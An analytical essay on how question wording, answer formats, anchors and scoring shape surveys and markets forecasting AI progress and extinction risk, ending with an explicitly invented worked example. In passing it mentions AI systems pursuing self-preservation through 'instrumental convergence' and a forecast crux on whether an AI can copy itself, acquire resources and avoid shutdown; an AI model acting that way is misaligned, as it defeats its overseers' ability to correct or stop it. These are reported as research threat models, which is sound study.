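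AI Digest's survey asked respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, but gave them a baseline that was too low. It listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the baseline, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct baseline gives $21.8 billion, so the old figure could account for about 40% of the miss. Epoch AI assumes that respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have given $19.2 billion and lowers the share to about 22%. On either estimate, most of the error came from the forecasters, who did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

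Starting values do not always have this effect. When the survey opened, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 24%. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

A question's definition can mislead readers who see only the resulting number. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its safety framework. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from "medium" to "high", and it did. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report such increases, so their forecasts were partly about the company's willingness to label its own products. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the framework, so the 40% forecast for that category can never resolve.

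The choice of questions determines which estimates are published, even if no question biases its answers. Epoch AI says the survey tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities and then serious risks. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Recruitment had a similar slant. Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% of AI researchers in 2023 gave 10% or more.

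The last choice is which figure to quote from the answers. The 2023 researchers' answers about "future AI advances" have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so quoting the mean triples the reported risk for the same question. Dates vary even more. Besides the 24 years to HLMI and the 93 years to FAOL, Grace and colleagues calculated a third figure by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years. Articles that cite the survey mostly quote the HLMI figure.

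The definition and the choice of which answer to report have affected AI researchers' published estimates more than the changes in presentation tested so far. For the public's estimates of extinction risk, the changes in presentation have had the larger effect.

### Whether expertise protects against presentation

That comparison would change if a list of rare events could also lower AI researchers' estimates by several orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen to their respondents, but they expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. They also think radically lower answers are unlikely because respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. On the direct extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little.

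The paper supports this argument with a less reliable result, that 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%. Elsewhere, the paper gives that group's median for the same outcome as 5%, so at least half gave 5% or less, and the two figures can't both be right. People who had thought little also had a median of 5% on that question.

The 9% and 5% are more trustworthy, but selection could explain the difference. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts, of whom the least concerned were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different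 goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came through one AI safety fellowship, and few people join such a programme without already taking the risk seriously.

Even if careful thought does raise estimates, the comparison measures how high people's answers are, not how easily a question changes them. Other results from the same survey suggest that expertise gives limited protection against the effects of question format. A change of format moved AI researchers' HLMI date by 17 years, even though they were forecasting progress in their own field. The selection objection doesn't show that their extinction estimates would fall sharply in a "1 in X" format, but it removes the main evidence that they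 wouldn't.

The existing data allow a better test for dates. Someone could check whether the 17-year gap is as wide among researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk as among those who had thought little. If it were, thinking about the subject would not have made them less prone to this effect.

### What resolved forecasts can settle

A format that produces lower or steadier numbers is not necessarily more accurate. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of AI risk in the 2022 tournament, and they also gave low probabilities to AI progress that then happened. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI performance:

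| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score it reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
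| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so together they provide little more evidence than a single outcome would. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more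 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A tournament with more AI questions would probably have favoured the experts, so even an accuracy record depends partly on which questions were chosen.

The results also show how much forecasts depend on the reference class. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who assumes little will change does well on such questions but badly on AI benchmarks. That assumption doesn't help estimate the risk of human extinction, because it predicts survival every year and would be correct every year until extinction happened.

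AI Digest's survey had similar results. Its respondents, who mostly expected HLMI soon, came very close on two of the five benchmarks and underestimated a third, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by 20 points. But as in the tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term views to trust, since those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The tournament will provide a harder test in 2030, when it resolves its question on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

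### The two timing formats and the milestones already reached

Comparing forecasts with milestones that AI has already reached could show whether AI Impacts' two timing formats deserve equal weight. Its survey covered 39 narrower tasks, and AI has since done some of them, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The combined forecast for that task was 27 years, but AI did it in three.

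The published forecasts for these tasks combine both formats, so it isn't possible to tell directly from them which format came closer. A rough estimate is possible if the formats differed by the same proportion on mathematics as on HLMI, where they gave 17 and 34 years and a combined figure of 24. Scaling the combined 27 years for mathematics in the same way gives 2042 for people asked for years and 2061 for people asked for probabilities. People asked for years would have been closer, but both groups would have been at least 16 years too late, an error about as large as the 19-year gap between them.

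Judging the formats only on milestones that AI has reached would also be unfair to the one that produced later dates. A respondent who answered "next year" to everything would look very accurate, because the tasks that AI still can't do would not count. Researchers in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, which suggests that some of the 2016 forecasts were too early.

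AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 list, including any that AI could already do. Each fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so such a task would still get a date in the future.

A fair test would score all the tasks. If AI reached a task *t* years after the survey, a respondent's score would be ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the slope of *F*, that person's fitted cumulative probability curve. This rewards people who put a lot of probability near the right date. If AI had not reached the task after *T* years, the score would be ln(1 − *F*(*T*)), which penalises people who were nearly sure it would have happened by then. The format with the higher average score would deserve more weight. The anonymised answers are public, so the main work left is to agree on which tasks AI has done, and when.

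## Ways to ask that reduce the question writer's influence

The writer of a forecasting question has to choose a definition, a deadline and an answer format, so no design removes the writer's influence completely. Organisers can make these choices jointly with people who expect different answers, vary them at random, or publish them so that readers can judge their effect. Most of these remedies need few resources, but researchers have tested few of them on questions about AI.

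### Writing the question with people who disagree

If someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects a catastrophe have to agree on a question's wording, each can remove anything that favours the other side. Researchers call it an adversarial collaboration when opponents design a test together.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts concerned about the risk. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below 1 million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

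For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Their views hardly moved. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

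One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Otherwise, the best questions mostly differed between the two groups. The concerned group's were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Economic effects and most measures of AI capability, which forecasting sites often ask about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

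The collaboration also showed how much the answers to the original question depended on its deadline. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The gap between the groups was 167-fold on the original question and 1.3-fold on the broader one. The two questions cover different events, so the change isn't a framing effect, but someone who reads only the forecasts for 2100 would miss most of what the groups agree on.

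None of this tests whether joint authorship produces less biased questions, because nobody randomly assigned some people a jointly written question and others a one-sided one. It would also be wrong to expect joint authorship to make opponents' beliefs converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

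A full collaboration takes a lot of time. If the medians are typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on this one. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examine whether language models can do some of the organising, such as structuring the debate and proposing experiments. Two people from each side could probably agree on the wording of a single survey question in an afternoon. They may choose a vague phrase that each side reads differently, so they should also write down a few borderline cases and say which ones count.

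### Finding the questions through interviews

Question writers also choose which questions to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees method gives part of that choice to the people whose views the questions are meant to inform. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event on the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution rules.

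Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate how informative each question was, as a percentage of the information gained by learning for certain whether AI causes extinction.

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows what such a percentage means. A person who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the risk to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

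*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The person's uncertainty, measured as entropy in nats, is 0.562 at a probability of 25%. Its expected value after the question resolves is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or 0.533, so the answer is expected to remove about 5% of that uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two platforms:

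| Question | Source | Share of an oracle's information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems block many citizens from voting, moving, or using their money, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Platform | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

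Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). The interview questions were also more often about concrete harms from AI (20%, compared with 7% of platform questions) and less often about the pace of AI progress (36%, compared with 48%).

The measure has limits. The top question nearly describes the start of the catastrophe, so a "yes" might come too late to be useful. The eight raters were mostly sceptical superforecasters making quick judgments about tiny probabilities, and a question that would change their forecasts might not change a worried expert's. The researchers also chose whom to interview and did the rewriting themselves, so their expectations could still influence the questions. Because the full process took so much work,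 they recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

### Letting forecasters choose the comparison

The question writer also has to decide whether to suggest anything to compare the event with. The collaboration shows how much this choice matters. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. A writer who prints a list of lightning deaths and lottery wins above a question is choosing a reference class for every forecaster.

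Respondents could write down the past events they think are most similar and say how often those ended in the outcome asked about before giving a forecast. This takes a minute or two, and somebody has to sort the written answers by reference class afterwards. Researchers can then report the median forecast for each class, which helps explain the forecasts.

The evidence that this improves accuracy is thin and comes from language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) told models to start from the historical frequency of similar events. Accuracy improved slightly in a simple analysis, but the gain was no longer significant in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between questions and between models.

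Asking for precedents may also favour sceptics. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration pointed out that a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while a worried forecaster has to argue that the future will break with the past. Organisers can check for this by asking only a random half of respondents for a reference class.

### Several versions, and two answers from each person

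A split-ballot experiment has little downside. If 800 people answer four versions of a question, 200 each, the error in each version's average is twice as large as it would be with all 800, but the error in the pooled average is no larger. A sample of 800 is also enough for the two-by-two test of format and examples for extinction questions. Randomisation can't reveal a bias that all the versions share, so the versions should differ in whatever the question writers suspect matters most.

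Researchers can also ask each respondent about timing in both formats, on separate pages. A random half should start with the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and the other half with the number of years until HLMI reaches a given probability. Suppose one respondent gives a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and then names 20 years as the date for a 50% chance. The researchers can show her both answers on one chart and ask which she would like to change. The first answers repeat AI Impacts' comparison between formats, and the revised answers show where people settle when they notice the conflict.

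Software can catch people who give a lower probability to war in the next three years than to war in one of those years. Such checks would have flagged the inconsistent answers about economic growth in the survey after the 2022 tournament. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends them for forecasts that nobody will be able to score for decades.

Asking for the same forecast in two formats to check consistency doubles the length of a question, so it suits one or two important milestones better than a list of 39 tasks. The check makes answers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and it can create false agreement because a tired respondent may copy the first answer into the second format.

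The same report proposes letting forecasters name their own cut-off points, such as the number of deaths they think has a 25% or a 1% chance of being exceeded. This removes partition dependence because the researcher no longer divides the range of answers. For dates, however, this is effectively a fixed-probabilities question, the format that produced the earlier HLMI forecasts, so the effect of that format remains.

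### A scale that covers small chances

A question about extinction should use a scale on which people can answer 0.001% as easily as 10%. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposes giving the public an event's probability *p* as −log₁₀(*p*), which rises by one each time an event becomes ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, having a birthday tomorrow 2.6, a royal flush in five cards 5.8, and a supernova close enough to harm life on Earth within a given year 8.8. On this scale the AI researchers' 5% is 1.3, the superforecasters' 0.38% is 2.4, and the public's 1 in 30 million is 7.5.

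Few of Ritchie's everyday events fall between 3 and 5, where someone who reasons from the extinction of mammal species would want to answer. A writer should fill such gaps, so that no region of the scale looks more normal than another:

| Chance | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | A die lands on five |
| 1 in 100 | A person dies in a car accident |
| 1 in 365 | A person has a birthday tomorrow |
| 1 in 10,000 | A typical mammal species dies out within a century |
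| 1 in 50,000 | A person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting |
| 1 in 300,000 | A person dies from lightning |
| 1 in 10 million | A newborn becomes US president |
| 1 in 292 million | A ticket wins the Powerball lottery jackpot |

Respondents would first pick the two examples their answer lies between, then choose a number between them. Nobody has tested this list. Its main danger is that people may pick the lowest example, as several did in the institute's later round. To measure that, organisers can give a random half of the sample a list that stops at 1 in 300,000. If the median moves, people are treating the list as a ranking, and their numbers mean little.

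### A first forecast before anyone else's

Respondents should record a forecast before they see a price, a group median or a published estimate. The organisers then show them that number and ask for a second forecast. *Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly suggests that team members make and explain a minimum number of forecasts alone before any discussion.

The two answers also make it possible to measure the pull of the displayed number:

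pull = (second forecast − first forecast) ÷ (displayed number − first forecast)

A person who goes from 1% to 3% after seeing 5% has moved half the distance in percentage points, which is a pull of 0.5. Some respondents should give a second forecast without seeing any number, because people also change their minds on reflection. For small probabilities, the calculation should use logarithms.

The extra answer takes seconds. Organisers should keep both sets of forecasts, because the first is more independent and the second, which will often be better informed, may be more accurate. The method fails when people already know the number, as participants in the 2022 tournament may have after reading the earlier estimates in their background material. Organisers should put such estimates after the first forecast and ask respondents which ones they already remember.

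### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

Nobody can pay forecasters for accuracy about extinction, because the result comes too late. Reciprocal scoring is a substitute. In the version Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. People who expect the other group to work hard and honestly should do best by working out the truth themselves.

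In an experiment with questions that resolved, forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that had neither incentive. The researchers then used the method on questions that nobody can resolve, asking superforecasters how much each of 13 US government policies would change deaths from COVID-19.

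Their own example shows the weakness. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 100 million, none of them gains by changing their own answer, even if the modelling would have given a better one. The problem disappears if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling and expect anyone who does it to reach the same result.

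For extinction caused by AI, the quick web search gives 5%. The theory in *Improving judgments of existential risk* can show how strongly such a number would attract answers. In its model, a forecaster's best answer is

(1 − *r*) × her estimate of the truth + *r* × her estimate of the others' average answer

where *r* is the share of her motivation that comes from the prize. The model assumes that each forecaster's information is independent, in which case she simply reports her own estimate. Now suppose that everyone has also seen one published number, which deserves a weight *w* in an honest estimate. Each forecaster knows that the others will move towards it, which is a reason to move further herself. Working this through, the weight she gives it becomes

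*w* ÷ (1 − *r*(1 − *w*))

If the number should get a weight of 20%, forecasters give it 33% when *r* is 0.5, 71% when *r* is 0.9, and 100% when they care only about the prize. So reciprocal scoring can magnify the influence of a starting value that everyone shares, and the resulting agreement is easy to mistake for evidence.

The usual safeguards are anonymous teams, forecasters who care about their records, and monitoring for collusion. These discourage laziness and cheating, but teams can still settle on a widely known number. Scoring people this way only after they have recorded a private forecast helps. Including questions that resolve within a year or two also helps, by exposing teams that agree only by convention.

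### Telling forecasters to ignore the number

The easiest remedy would be an instruction to ignore starting values. Schoenegger and colleagues tried one on language models, which is relevant because some crowd forecasts now include both people and AI systems. They tested 38 prompts on four 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B), using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt told the model: "Ensure that your prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions."

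The instruction did not improve the forecasts. The average squared error was 0.001 higher than with a plain request, a difference that chance easily explains (adjusted *p* = 0.997). Its clearest effect was to bring the models' forecasts closer to 50%. They were 11.9 points away on average, the closest of any prompt, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request.

The experiment tested accuracy, not resistance to anchoring, because the researchers did not give the models starting values to ignore. Another prompt came closer to testing this by including sample forecasts of 65%, 40% and 55% on unrelated questions. The models' average forecast was 47.2% with that prompt and 45.3% with the plain request. This shift towards the samples is small enough that it could have other causes. Much stronger models have since replaced all four and may respond differently.

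Until someone measures how much numbers placed in prompts shift AI forecasts, organisers should treat AI forecasters like human ones and withhold the group forecast until they have answered. If a model can search the web, this means blocking the pages that show that forecast.

### Opening a market by sealed bids

A market can also collect views before it shows a number. Each trader privately states the highest price at which they would buy a contract and the lowest at which they would sell one, and the organiser opens the market at the price that lets the most contracts change hands. Suppose a contract is worth $1 if the event happens. Four buyers would pay up to 12, 8, 5 and 3 cents for one, and four sellers would accept at least 1, 2, 4 and 9 cents. At any price from 4 to 5 cents, three buyers and three sellers can trade. No other price allows more than two trades, so the market opens at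 the midpoint, 4.5 cents, which implies a 4.5% chance.

The traders then set the opening price, which matters because they earn so little by correcting a moderately wrong one. Stock exchanges have long opened trading in a similar way. An obscure AI question may attract only a handful of bidders, however, and one eccentric bid can then move the price. In that case the organiser can instead collect sealed forecasts, start the automated market maker at their median, and state how many people contributed. Having no opening price is riskier. In the Frankfurt experiment, prices went badly wrong in two of the groups without a starting point.

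Sealed bids suit the questions for 2030 that conditional trees produce. They can't fix a market on human extinction, because traders could never collect on a correct "yes".

### Publishing the range and the wording

Organisers who have asked several versions of a question should report the median for each and put the lowest and highest in the headline. Two numbers can express uncertainty that comes from ignorance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, if only the known side has one, and at most 4/6, if all four do. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance, rather than randomness, dominates in AI risk.

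The range of forecasts across question formats is a crude measure, because it depends on which formats the organisers tried, and one unusual version could widen it greatly. Readers may also mistake it for a confidence interval, so it should appear beside a separate figure for how much individual forecasters disagreed.

Reports should publish each number with the question's full wording, any examples, the order of the questions and any forecasts respondents had seen. This takes only space, and it lets outsiders find mistakes. Without the institute's printed wording, titotal could not have shown that the three-scenario question measured vote shares. Publishing the wording does little if people quote the number alone, so the sentence that gives the number should also state the event. "A 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment" is harder to misquote than "5%" with a definition in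 an appendix.

### One question taken through the whole procedure

Take the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. All the answers below are invented.

Two worried experts and two sceptics first agree to define the event as McCaslin and colleagues did, with the world population falling below 5,000 before 2100 and AI as a proximate cause. They decide that a virus designed by a person with an obedient AI counts. The worried experts also want to include futures in which people survive without power, so the survey covers those separately. A companion question for 2030 comes from interviews and is about whether METR or a similar group will find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

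The organisers recruit 800 people and assign them at random to four groups of 200. Half answer as a percentage and half as "1 in X", and half of the people using each format see the list of eight examples. In every group, a random half name a reference class first. Nobody sees an earlier estimate.

After each person first answers, the software shows their probability in the other format, so that 2% appears as "1 in 50", and invites them to correct it. It also points out any conflict with their forecast of extinction from all causes. Everyone then sees the combined median, 0.4%, and answers again.

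| Group (invented medians) | First answer | After seeing the other format | After seeing the group's 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, no examples | 3% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Percentage, with examples | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| "1 in X", no examples | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| "1 in X", with examples | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The highest median is 150 times the lowest in the first column, 15 times in the second and five times in the third. The drop from 150 to 15 happens because people notice that they have given a number they don't believe. The drop from 15 to five is less reassuring, since all four groups have just seen the same number. The organisers therefore take the headline from the second column:

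| Published entry (all figures invented) | |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 | Medians from 0.1% to 1.5%, depending on format and examples |
| First answers, before any check | Medians from 0.02% to 3% |
| Middle half of individual answers | 0.01% to 5% |
| People who compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species | Median 4% |
| People who compared it with earlier technologies | Median 0.05% |
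| If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 (20% likely) | 1.2% |
| If no evaluator does | 0.2% |
| Market on the 2030 question | Opened at 18% from 60 sealed bids |
| Wording, examples, question order and anonymised answers | Printed in full |

The two conditional forecasts are consistent with the combined median, since 0.2 × 1.2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.4%. In 2030 one of them will become the current estimate, so readers know when to expect a change.

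An official can use both ends of the range. With 8 billion people alive, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.1% and 12 million if it is 1.5%. If the programme is worth its cost at the lower figure, the official doesn't need to decide which format is right. One sceptic in the real collaboration made a similar point, writing that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. If the programme is worth its cost only at the higher figure, the decision depends on the question's wording, and the official should know that before spending the money.
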